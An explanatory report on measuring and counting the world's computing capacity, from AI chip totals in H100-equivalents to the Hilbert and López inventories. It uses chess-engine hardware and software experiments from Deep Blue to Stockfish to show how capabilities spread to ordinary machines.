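# The Growth of the World's Computing Power and Who Can Run Advanced AI

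## Computing power: how it is measured, used and rented

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of machines to carry out calculations. In May 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, built around 480 custom chess chips, beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. IBM alone decided who played against it. By mid-2026, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle had the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI hardware. By November, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had replaced it as the largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Much of this hardware is for rent. The AI company Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, and smaller customers can rent a single machine over the network for a few hours.

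Whether more computing power in the world lets more people run the most capable AI depends on how much hardware exists, how much of it one running model needs, and who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. There are many figures for the hardware, but they use different units and count different things.

### Units

In the 1980s and 1990s, the most common measure of a computer's speed was instructions per second, usually given in millions (MIPS). An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a value from memory. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, used MIPS for an inventory of the world's computers between 1986 and 2007. They chose it because the statistics existed, and did not claim it was better in theory. A machine's MIPS rating depends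 partly on its processor design and on how fast it moves data in and out, so the unit favours some designs over others.

Supercomputers and graphics chips are usually rated in FLOP/s instead. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Hilbert and López converted FLOP/s into MIPS where they had to, but any such conversion depends on how many instructions an arithmetic operation is assumed to be worth.

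Two published ratings of Deep Blue's speed differ by a factor of about 700. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of his chips did for a single chess position. The machine searched 200 million positions a second, so he rated it at about 8 trillion operations a second. IBM's *Deep Blue* page lists the same 200 million positions but a processing speed of 11.38 billion FLOP/s. The FLOP/s figure probably covers only the general-purpose processors, since searching chess positions takes very little decimal arithmetic. A later computer rated at 8 trillion FLOP/s would equal one Deep Blue by Hsu's figure and about 700 by IBM's, but neither comparison measures how well it would play chess.

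Even totals given in FLOP/s may not be comparable, because chips can store numbers with more or fewer binary digits, or bits. A chip can process more 8-bit numbers each second than 16-bit or 32-bit ones, but 8-bit numbers are less precise. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed, and sometimes the gain is larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found, on limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on a chip's dedicated matrix circuits ran roughly ten times as fast as the chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic about twenty times as fast. Comparing a recent total in 8-bit operations with an older total in 32-bit operations could therefore show twentyfold growth even if no chips had been added.

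Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits partly corrects for differences in precision. Epoch AI uses this measure under the name Total Processing Performance. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits gets the same score at both. The measure removes only part of the tenfold jump in speed between 32 and 16 bits, because halving the bits accounts for only a factor of two.

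The most convenient unit for AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch uses 8-bit operations because it understands them to be common practice, both for running models and for training them at the major laboratories.

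Counting in H100e can give a different picture from counting chips. Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies, rose by about 65 per cent in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The total computing power of those shipments doubled in the same quarter because the newer chips were faster.

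### Sales, stock and chips in operation

A figure for "the world's AI compute" may refer to the chips sold in a given quarter or year, the stock built up from all past sales, or the chips that are switched on. Most of the public evidence concerns sales, and even that is indirect. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by splitting the company's reported revenue between chip types and dividing by estimated prices. In most of the resulting 90 per cent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million Blackwell-generation chips by October 2025, excluding China, while Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The estimates are therefore close enough to establish orders of magnitude but too imprecise to settle differences of a few per cent.

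Sales and stock also grow at different rates. Suppose companies sell 100 units of compute in the first year, 250 in the second and 625 in the third. Sales grow 2.5-fold each year, while the stock grows from 100 to 350 to 975, or 3.5-fold and then 2.8-fold. The stock's growth rate settles to that of sales only after several years of steady growth.

Chips do not start running as soon as they are delivered, because they still need buildings, power and cabling. They typically fail or are retired by their owners after about three to six years. Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its totals. This matters little while growth is this fast, because if sales rise 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up under 3 per cent of everything sold. It would matter much more if sales levelled off.

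The last gap is between a machine's peak speed and the speed it achieves. Ratings in FLOP/s and H100e are peak speeds taken from specifications. Deep Blue's chips could together have searched about a billion positions a second, but by Hsu's account the whole system sustained a fifth of that. In AI chips the usual bottleneck is memory, because the arithmetic circuits have to wait for numbers to arrive. Epoch's hardware study found that chips' computational performance doubled about every 2.3 years, while the speed at which they read from memory doubled about every 4.1 years.

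For this reason, H100e is a better guide to some uses than to others. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index for the hardware that runs finished models. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated that the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold when measured by suitability for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). It grew 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations. A count in H100e can therefore seriously understate how quickly the capacity to run models is growing.

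### Converting growth rates

Some sources give growth as an annual factor and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *g*ᵀ over *T* years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *T* gives

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *g*.

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln 3.3 = 0.693 / 1.194 = 0.58 years, or 7 months. Conversely, a doubling time of *m* months gives an annual growth factor of 2 to the power 12/*m*. If a source gives only a starting and a final value *n* years apart, the annual factor is the *n*th root of the final value divided by the starting value.

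Despite its title, that estimate comes from a trend in quarterly sales, not in the stock. A newer paper from the same organisation, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown more slowly, by about 2.5× a year since 2024. The earlier estimate is higher mainly because it includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about 6× a year, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Over five years, doubling every seven months (3.3× a year) compounds to almost 400-fold growth, and doubling every nine months (2.5× a year) to about 100-fold. Anyone extending such a trend should therefore say which years it came from.

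### Training a model and running it

Training is the calculation that creates a model. A program shows the model a very large body of text or images and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Inference is using the finished model to get answers or actions, during which the weights stay fixed.

Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate of training computation for any model in Epoch's database was about 940 septillion operations (9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP), for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so another model may have used more. To finish a training run of this size within months, a developer has to spread it over a very large number of chips and keep them synchronized.

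Inference takes far less computation per answer than training does. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights, that is 3.2 trillion operations per token. Astra's size is not public, but the computation used to train it would be enough for a model with 1.6 trillion weights to write about 290 trillion tokens. One running copy of that model, writing 35 tokens a second, would need around 270,000 years to write them.

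The minimum hardware for a single copy therefore depends mostly on memory rather than arithmetic, because the chips need fast access to all the weights. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example in which a model of this size, which takes up 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, runs on 20 H100s. Real services need more memory than this because each conversation also takes up space. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled Kimi K2.6, then the most capable model with freely downloadable weights on Epoch's index, on racks of 72 newer Nvidia chips. In both examples a copy needs tens of chips, while the largest data centres hold the equivalent of hundreds of thousands.

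The same example shows why running a large model for one person is wasteful. For every token, the 20 chips must read all 1.6 terabytes from memory, which takes about 27 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chips run at under 1 per cent of their peak speed. A company with many customers can process their requests together, reading each weight once and using it for all of them. Someone with a private machine and a single conversation cannot share each read among many requests, which is one reason most people do not run large models themselves even when they could obtain the weights.

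### Own machines, rented machines and hosted models

There are three basic ways to use a model, and they differ in who holds the hardware and who holds the weights.

| Way of using a model | Who holds the hardware | Who holds the weights | Which company can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one's own machine | The user | The user | None, once the user has the weights |
| On rented machines | A cloud provider | The user, who loads them onto the provider's machines | The cloud provider |
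| As a hosted model | The company that offers the model, or a cloud provider behind it | The company that offers the model | That company, or the cloud provider behind it |

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computers over the network. To run a model on a rented computer, a customer still needs the model's weights. The customer has them if it trained the model, or can download them if the developer has released them to the public, which makes it an open-weight model. With a hosted model, the customer sends requests to a company, which returns answers and keeps the weights under its control. The customer needs a connection and the company's consent, but not hardware or weights.

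These arrangements are often layered. Anthropic offers hosted models to the public but also rents computing power itself. It uses Colossus 1 and is a cloud customer for Google's TPUs. A person who asks one of its Claude models a question may therefore be relying on weights that Anthropic holds and chips that another company owns. Any company can also download and host open-weight models, so a user whom one host turns away can go to another or rent a machine and load the weights directly.

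The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of that capacity runs their own models and some runs other people's. Nvidia also sells chips and then rents them back for its own cloud service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore separately records how much compute the leading developers use, whoever owns it. A hyperscaler's share of the chips shows how many potential tenants it could accept or refuse, but is a poor guide to how many people can run a particular model, because a tenant also needs the model's weights.

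## Chess computers from Deep Blue to the phone, 1997 to 2021

Chess is an example of an ability that moved from a machine only IBM could run to a phone. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and a commercial program on a small server did the same in 2006. By 2014 a phone was beating a leading program from 2006. Hardware and programs both improved in those years, and several experiments tried to measure how much each contributed.

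### Deep Blue's two kinds of processor

Deep Blue was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a commercial supercomputer made of workstations (nodes) joined by a fast network, with special chess hardware added. It had 30 nodes, each with one 120 MHz general-purpose processor and 16 chess chips. In a typical search, as Hsu described it, one node searched the first four plies (a ply is one move by one player), which increased the number of positions about a thousandfold. All 30 nodes then searched four plies further from those positions in software. The chess chips searched the last four plies and also followed any pending captures, so that the machine did not judge a position in the middle of an exchange.

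The software therefore covered two thirds of the search depth but less than 1 per cent of the positions. The chips searched the rest, each at 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Every chip had an 8 × 8 array of circuits, matching the squares of a chessboard, that worked out all the available moves at once. Other circuits on the chip scored features such as king safety and pawn structure.

IBM's figure of 11.38 billion FLOP/s comes from LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer solving a large set of linear equations. The TOP500 list uses LINPACK to rank the world's fastest supercomputers. Its entry for Deep Blue, *SP P2SC 120 MHz*, ranks the machine 259th in June 1997 and 388th that November. The entry lists 32 ordinary processors, two more than Hsu reports, and no chess chips, which could not have run the benchmark. The LINPACK figure therefore covers only the ordinary processors, which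 searched fewer than one in a hundred of the positions Deep Blue examined.

Comparisons between Deep Blue and a phone can be very misleading because the result depends on how Deep Blue's speed is measured. High-end phones now exceed 1 trillion FLOP/s, according to *How much faster are computers today?* (Friedel, 2026). A phone at that speed equals 88 Deep Blues by the LINPACK figure, but only an eighth of one by Hsu's count of operations. Hsu's figure is closer to the work that Deep Blue did during a game, but it assumes that a general-purpose computer would imitate the chips step by step. A programmer would not do that, and Hsu noted that some of the chips' methods would be unacceptably slow in software. Most of the phone's trillion FLOP/s also come from its graphics processor, which conventional chess programs do not use.

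Deep Blue, too, relied on more than speed. The 1996 version was level with Kasparov after four games, but he had found its weaknesses by then and won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu's team put chess knowledge ahead of speed. They passed up software work that could have made the machine two to four times as fast, and they made the scoring of each positional feature adjustable between games.

In early 1997, they got a rough test of this approach by accident. A hardware bug and a reduced clock speed had slowed a single chess chip to about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a PC. The chip still won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs. Since the search speeds were about equal, its advantage probably came from how it evaluated positions. Hsu warned against reading much into the size of the win, because the chip had repeatedly exploited the same positional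 weaknesses in its opponents.

### Champion-level chess on ordinary machines

In 1999 Hsu thought that a new chess chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion as early as 2000. A desktop computer first did so in 2006, without a chess chip.

Deep Fritz, a program from the German company ChessBase, drew 4–4 in October 2002 with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov. It ran on eight 900 MHz Pentium III processors and searched around three million positions a second, according to ChessBase. Deep Fritz won their rematch in Bonn in late 2006 by 4–2, according to the world chess federation's notice *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (FIDE, 2006). This time it ran on a server with two dual-core Intel processors. Doggers, in *Kramnik-Deep Fritz starts today*, put its speed at about eight million positions a second, against 1.5 million on a standard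 notebook. A photograph of the screen in Friedel (2022), *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, shows 9.46 million during the second game. Deep Fritz therefore beat a world champion while searching less than a twentieth as many positions per second as Deep Blue.

The match was somewhat closer than the score, because Kramnik overlooked a mate in one in the second game, which was heading for a draw. Had he drawn it, the match would have ended 3.5–2.5, the same score as in 1997. On the other hand, Kramnik had received the program months in advance to look for weaknesses, and during play he could see its prepared opening moves on a screen.

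Deep Fritz was not even the strongest program of its day. Jeroen Noomen, who prepared openings for the rival program Rybka, put Fritz 10 about a hundred rating points behind it, according to *Rybka's immortal game*. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of the available points. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 means 91 per cent.

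Phones followed within three years. In August 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 played in the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires, one of the few tournaments that still admitted computers. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reported that it scored 9.5 out of 10, which corresponds to a rating of 2938. The program ran on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz processor, according to *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page from HIARCS, which made the program's engine (the part that chooses the moves).

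That rating is higher than any Kasparov achieved, but it is based on only ten games against much weaker players. By the Elo formula, a score of 95 per cent implies a rating about 510 points above the opponents' average, which was therefore only about 2430. If Pocket Fritz had drawn one of the games it won, its rating for the tournament would have been about 130 points lower. The tournament is good evidence that a phone could beat grandmasters, but weaker evidence that it could have beaten a world champion.

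Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested a claim he had heard from two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, that chess engines had improved over the previous decade only because computers had become faster. He ran Komodo 8, then at the top of a leading rating list, on a 2013 LG phone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine from 2006, on a modern quad-core desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long on the phone as on the desktop to search the opening position to a depth of 20 plies.

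The engines played from three starting positions, each taking both colours. Komodo won four games and drew two. A score of 5–1 corresponds to a lead of 280 rating points, though six games are too few to measure the lead precisely. The fiftyfold handicap is also uncertain, because Silver measured it with Komodo, and Shredder may have run less efficiently on a processor that did not exist when it was written. Silver was also writing for ChessBase, which sold Komodo. Even so, Komodo, the newer engine, did not lose a game on a much slower machine, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all the progress came from hardware.

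### A modern engine on old hardware

Such matches change both the program and the machine. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) kept the program fixed and varied the computing power. In forecasts of advanced AI, a hardware overhang exists when there is far more hardware than a newly possible program needs.

Hippke chose Stockfish 8, a free engine from 2016 and one of the strongest conventional engines, which search without a neural network. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine in a game while keeping the thinking time fixed. The restricted versions played 10,000 matches against one another and against older engines, which linked the results to established ratings. Hippke then used published benchmarks to convert search speeds into MIPS, and MIPS into the approximate year in which home computers reached that speed.

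Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, had a rating of roughly 3400 at about 100,000 MIPS. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2850, which Hippke took as Kasparov's level. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a home-computer processor from 1994, reaches 70 MIPS. A home computer running Stockfish 8 could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did.

Hippke estimated the gain from software by comparing this curve with the ratings of each year's best engines on the hardware of their time. The widest gap between the two was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The gap was narrower on the very slow machines of the 1980s, which had too little computing power for any program to do much. Hippke estimated an error of perhaps 20 per cent in the computing power and up to two years in the dates.

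A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke published a version that others could repeat. It started from a public rating list on which Stockfish 8 scored 3302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played the engine against a copy with half the thinking time, then kept halving the time and playing each copy against the next, adding up the rating points lost at each step. Every second step is shown here.

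| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | – |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 | 34 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 536 |

The first sixteenfold cut in computing power lowers the engine's rating by fewer than 100 points, and the last lowers it by about 900. The small loss at the top helps to explain why champion-level chess spread so completely. Someone whose computer was 16 times slower than the best available had a slightly weaker engine that was still far stronger than any human. The point at which gains shrink varies between engines, however. In an earlier experiment with Houdini 3, the gain from each doubling stayed above 70 points up to about four million positions per move, whereas for Stockfish 8 it had already dropped below 70 at about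 one million.

On the new chart, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while the PC engines of the time did not reach it until around 2006, again a gap of about ten years. Hippke thought this chart was more accurate because it used Stockfish's measured speed on real processors instead of converting through MIPS.

The dates are still approximate. In one of Hippke's benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examined 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. At the baseline of 22.5 seconds per move, it would examine about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating of nearly 2980. This would put the champion's level in 1995 or earlier. Hippke allowed for an error of "a factor of a few" when matching speeds to years that far back, which may explain the difference.

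Two other errors work in opposite directions. Hippke reduced the speed of the simulated old machines but not their memory, so they had more memory than real ones. But Stockfish 8 was not written for such machines, and Hippke guessed that adapting it could make it run a few times faster on them. A more basic problem is that Kasparov earned his rating against people, while Stockfish earned its rating against other engines. Hsu had found with his chess chip that a machine's margin over other machines can be a poor guide to how well it plays against a human. "Kasparov's level" is therefore approximate, although an error of 100 rating points would change the estimated computing power by only about a factor of two.

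### An old engine on modern hardware

Slowing a new engine down is only half of the comparison, because programmers tune engines for the computers of their day. Some of what looks like better software may be a better fit to bigger machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed two matches to separate these effects. In one, the old engine plays on its own hardware and the new engine gets only as much computing power as it needs to win. In the other, the new engine plays on modern hardware and the old engine gets as much computing power as it needs to win. The results could differ widely. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs 1 per cent of the old hardware's computing power, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's.

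The public rating list that Hippke searched for *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* had no example of an old engine on a modern machine. Hippke therefore rented a server and played Rebel 6, an engine from the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13. Both had the same time and memory, and neither had a library of openings. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it about 940 rating points behind Stockfish, give or take 63.

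Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 at this speed, so Rebel's rating on modern hardware was about 2690. Rebel had been rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium from 1994, and examining roughly 200 times as many positions per move had raised its rating by only 274 points. Stockfish on the modern machine was rated 1,215 points higher than Rebel on the Pentium. Faster hardware accounted for 23 per cent of that difference and better programming for the other 77 per cent.

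These percentages depend on the order of the swap. Hippke gave the old engine new hardware first and credited the rest of the gain to software. Moving the new engine onto the old machine first would probably give a different split, because engines do not gain equally from the same increase in speed. The gap can also be measured in computing power instead of points. In a separate trial, Rebel had to examine 16 million positions per move to match Stockfish 13 at 20,000, or 800 times as many. That ratio is near the top of the range Hippke found by slowing Stockfish 8 down, though engines count positions slightly differently.

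The two tests that mixed old and new hardware and software matter more than the percentages for understanding how champion-level chess spread. On a computer some 25 years newer than itself, Rebel reached a rating of 2690, still short of Kasparov's level, although more thinking time would have brought it closer. Stockfish 8 reached that level on hardware from the mid-1990s. By the time of the Deep Blue match, a great many people already owned a powerful enough computer but lacked the program.

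### Beyond conventional chess engines

A similar swap gave a similar result for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of values for its variables. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

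SAT solvers and conventional chess engines may run so well on old machines because both are compact programs that search through possibilities. Hippke also tried Leela Chess Zero, which is built around a large neural network, and found that it handled slower hardware considerably worse than conventional engines, especially without a graphics processor. Hippke estimated its rating on a 200 MHz Pentium at about 3000, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with half the computing power.

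A factor of two is small beside the gains from software. Memory is a harder limit, because a slow computer can take more time, but a network that does not fit in memory may not run at all. Hippke pointed out that older 32-bit processors can use at most 4 gigabytes of memory, and a language model with 1.6 trillion weights needs 400 times that at 8 bits per weight. If advanced AI depends on chips with large, fast memories, Hippke argued, older computers add nothing to the overhang, which can grow only as manufacturers make more of those chips.

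Whether a neural network can run on an old machine depends on its size. Stockfish has used one to judge positions since version 12, and the engine still runs on ordinary processors because the network is small. People may also lack access to a program even when suitable hardware exists. Google's AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, and after nine hours of training it could beat the strongest engines in the world. Google did not release it, and chess players got an engine of that kind only when the volunteers behind Leela trained their own network.

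## Counts of the world's computing capacity, 1986 to 2015

The number of copies of a program that could run at once depends on how much computing power each copy needs, which the chess experiments measured, and on how much exists. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second in 2007. In 2012 they published a total for 2007 that was about 30 times as large, because it included special-purpose chips. The research group AI Impacts estimated that capacity at the end of 2015 was between 1 and 7.5 times this larger total, which implies that growth was much slower after 2007 than before.

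### How Hilbert and López built their inventory

The inventory covers 60 technologies, 21 analogue and 39 digital. Most of them, such as books, television and telephone lines, store or transmit information. For computing, Hilbert and López counted six families of general-purpose computer: personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, videogame consoles, mobile phones (including handheld organisers) and pocket calculators. They called a computer general-purpose if its user decides what it does.

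For each family, they estimated how many devices were in use and how many instructions per second each could execute, then multiplied the two. They had to treat devices of different ages separately because people keep using old machines after faster ones come out. If 100 computers bought last year run at 1,000 MIPS each and 100 bought this year run at 1,600, their combined capacity is 260,000 MIPS. Using the newer speed for all 200 would overstate the total as 320,000.

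Hilbert and López reported in 2012 that they had drawn their computing figures from about 300 sources, including official statistics, manufacturers' sales figures and lists of computer speeds compiled by individuals. They filled gaps by interpolation and looked for a reasonable middle value when sources disagreed. Where they had no data for a country, they used one profile for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and another for the rest of the world.

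Estimating computing capacity takes fewer inputs than estimating storage or communication capacity. López and Hilbert (2012) explained in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* that for those two they also had to estimate how tightly people compressed their data. Even so, they considered the computing figures the least solid of the three, because researchers have no agreed measure of a computer's performance and because a better program gets more out of the same hardware. To adjust for better software, they would have had to know which algorithms each kind of device ran, and how often. Nobody collected such statistics, so the totals are for hardware alone.

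### Who had the capacity

The table combines the general-purpose totals from the 2011 paper with the 2012 totals for all the computers they counted.

| Year | General-purpose computers, instructions per second | All computers counted, instructions per second | General-purpose share | Where the general-purpose capacity was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 41% | Pocket calculators 41%, personal computers 33%, servers and mainframes 17%, consoles 9% |
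| 1993 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁶ | 20% | Mostly personal computers, servers and mainframes |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 16% | Personal computers 86%, phones 3% |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.96 × 10²⁰ | 3% | Personal computers 66%, consoles 25%, phones 6%, servers and mainframes 3% |

Supercomputers always held less than 0.5 per cent of general-purpose capacity, and in 2007 they held 0.03 per cent. Almost all general-purpose capacity was in mass-market machines: personal computers, game consoles and handheld devices. If a program could run on one such machine, a very large number of people could run it.

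The 2011 paper's best-known growth rate, 58 per cent a year, is per person, although this is not clear from its abstract. Because the population also grew, the totals in the table rose faster, by 61 per cent a year, which is the figure Hilbert and López gave in 2012.

Based on the rounded totals, general-purpose capacity grew by about 47 per cent a year from 1986 to 1993, 82 per cent from 1993 to 2000 and 56 per cent from 2000 to 2007. Hilbert and López also compared each year's capacity with the sum of all previous years' capacity since 1977. When capacity grows steadily, this ratio approximates the annual growth rate. It was roughly 40 per cent until the early 1990s, peaked at 88 per cent in 1998 and then fell to about 60 per cent, so growth in general-purpose capacity had begun to slow well before the inventory ended.

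### The 2007 total in Deep Blues

Hsu estimated that Deep Blue did the work of about 8 trillion instructions a second. At that rate, the 2007 total of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second equals 800,000 nominal Deep Blues. At IBM's rating of 11.38 billion FLOP/s, with one instruction treated as one FLOP, it equals about 560 million.

Neither figure is a count of machines that could have played like Deep Blue. For example, Hilbert and López counted 3.4 billion mobile phones for 2007, with a combined capacity of 3.7 × 10¹⁷ instructions a second. That equals about 46,000 Deep Blues by Hsu's measure, but the average phone had only about 110 million instructions a second (MIPS). Hippke found that Stockfish 8 needs 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level. The average phone of 2007 may therefore have been fast enough for champion-level chess, but Stockfish 8 was not written until 2016.

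This comparison is rough too. The two MIPS figures come from different benchmarks, many phones were slower than average, and some would have had too little memory. But for the same phones, the count is in the tens of thousands if one divides by Deep Blue's speed and in the billions if one divides by what a good program needs.

People made similar comparisons as soon as the inventory came out, a few days before IBM's Watson computer competed on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. On a mailing list about computer clusters, someone suggested that a machine that tied with a human must be on a par with humans. Leitl (2011), in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, replied by posting the text of the inventory paper. Hilbert and López described the 2007 total as more than 25,000 times as powerful as Watson. Again, this ratio does not show how many computers could have won the quiz.

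### Special-purpose chips and the larger total

The larger 2007 total, 1.96 × 10²⁰ instructions a second, includes chips that do a fixed job inside other equipment. Hilbert and López counted three kinds: digital signal processors, which translate between analogue and digital signals in devices such as modems and CD players; microcontrollers, which run appliances and cars; and graphics processors (GPUs), which draw the images on a screen.

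AI Impacts later put the capacity of these chips at 32 times that of general-purpose computers. That ratio probably comes from dividing the rounded shares, 97 per cent by 3 per cent. Dividing the totals gives about 30.

Microcontrollers made up 90 per cent of the special-purpose capacity in 1986, but by 2007 GPUs made up 97 per cent of it. GPUs therefore account for about 1.8 × 10²⁰ of the world total of 1.96 × 10²⁰. This makes the total much less robust than one would expect from a count that covers 60 technologies. Manufacturers rated GPUs in FLOP/s, and Hilbert and López had to convert those ratings into MIPS, so an error in that conversion would carry over almost in full to the total.

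They also presented the special-purpose figure as a partial count. They wanted to show that these chips had more capacity than general-purpose computers and that the gap was growing, and three large groups were enough for that. They noted that a complete list would have to include every roulette wheel, since a roulette wheel is an analogue machine for generating random numbers.

In 2007 very few owners could have run a program they chose on a graphics chip, so the smaller total better reflects what people could do with their machines at the time. The larger total is more useful for questions about AI, because it includes the type of chip that developers later used for it.

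### Idle time, memory and network links

Both totals measure what the machines could do if they all ran at full capacity. To estimate how much of the general-purpose capacity people used, Hilbert and López multiplied it by the time users spent at each kind of device, and got 6 to 9 per cent of the installed capacity. Servers and supercomputers run for more hours a day than home computers, so they make up a larger share of the capacity in use than of the installed capacity. In 2007 servers and mainframes accounted for 11 per cent of the capacity in use and supercomputers for 4 per cent. Actual use was lower still, because a processor does very little while its user reads a page.

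The inventory has no separate figure for working memory. Hilbert and López assumed that a computer's MIPS rating already reflected it. That is reasonable for comparing the speeds of ordinary computers, but it doesn't show whether a particular program would fit in a computer's memory. A thousand phones together may match a server's speed even if none of them can hold a program that the server runs easily.

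Adding up devices also does not account for how well they are connected. If every internet subscription in 2007 had run continuously at its advertised speed, the traffic would have come to 13.6 zettabytes (13.6 × 10²¹ bytes) a year. The main long-distance links could carry about 68 exabytes a year, or half a per cent of that. Spare home computers could help with work that splits into independent pieces, but they could not exchange data fast enough to act as one large machine.

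Even for work that is easily split among many computers, volunteers contributed only a tiny part of the world's computing capacity. In Folding@home, people lend their computers to simulate proteins. Naik (2014), in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported that this was the largest distributed project and ran at 18 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while the fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, ran at 34 × 10¹⁵. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Folding@home used less than 0.01 per cent of even the 2007 world total.

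### AI Impacts' estimate for 2015

Naik also guessed that all the world's computers together could perform 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s in early 2014. The guess may be so high partly because Naik misread Hilbert and López's 6.4 × 10¹⁸ as the number of instructions that computers actually carried out, when it is the number they could have carried out. Naik then put full capacity about 100 times above actual use, which would have allowed for idle time twice.

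AI Impacts (2016) rejected the guess because the hardware would have cost too much. The cheapest hardware it knew of was GPUs, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $1 a year if they last three years. At that price, even 10²² FLOP/s would cost $10 trillion a year, around 13 per cent of world output.

AI Impacts then used the same price to make its own estimate:

1. The world spent somewhere between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015. The range is wide because the published market figures differed greatly, and AI Impacts could not tell why.
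2. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that money would buy 1 × 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
3. If hardware lasts three years and people bought as much in each of the two previous years, the stock is three times that, or 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
4. Buyers had probably bought less in earlier years, and much of what they bought was not the cheapest hardware. To allow for this, AI Impacts divided the lower figure by four, which gave 7.5 × 10¹⁹.
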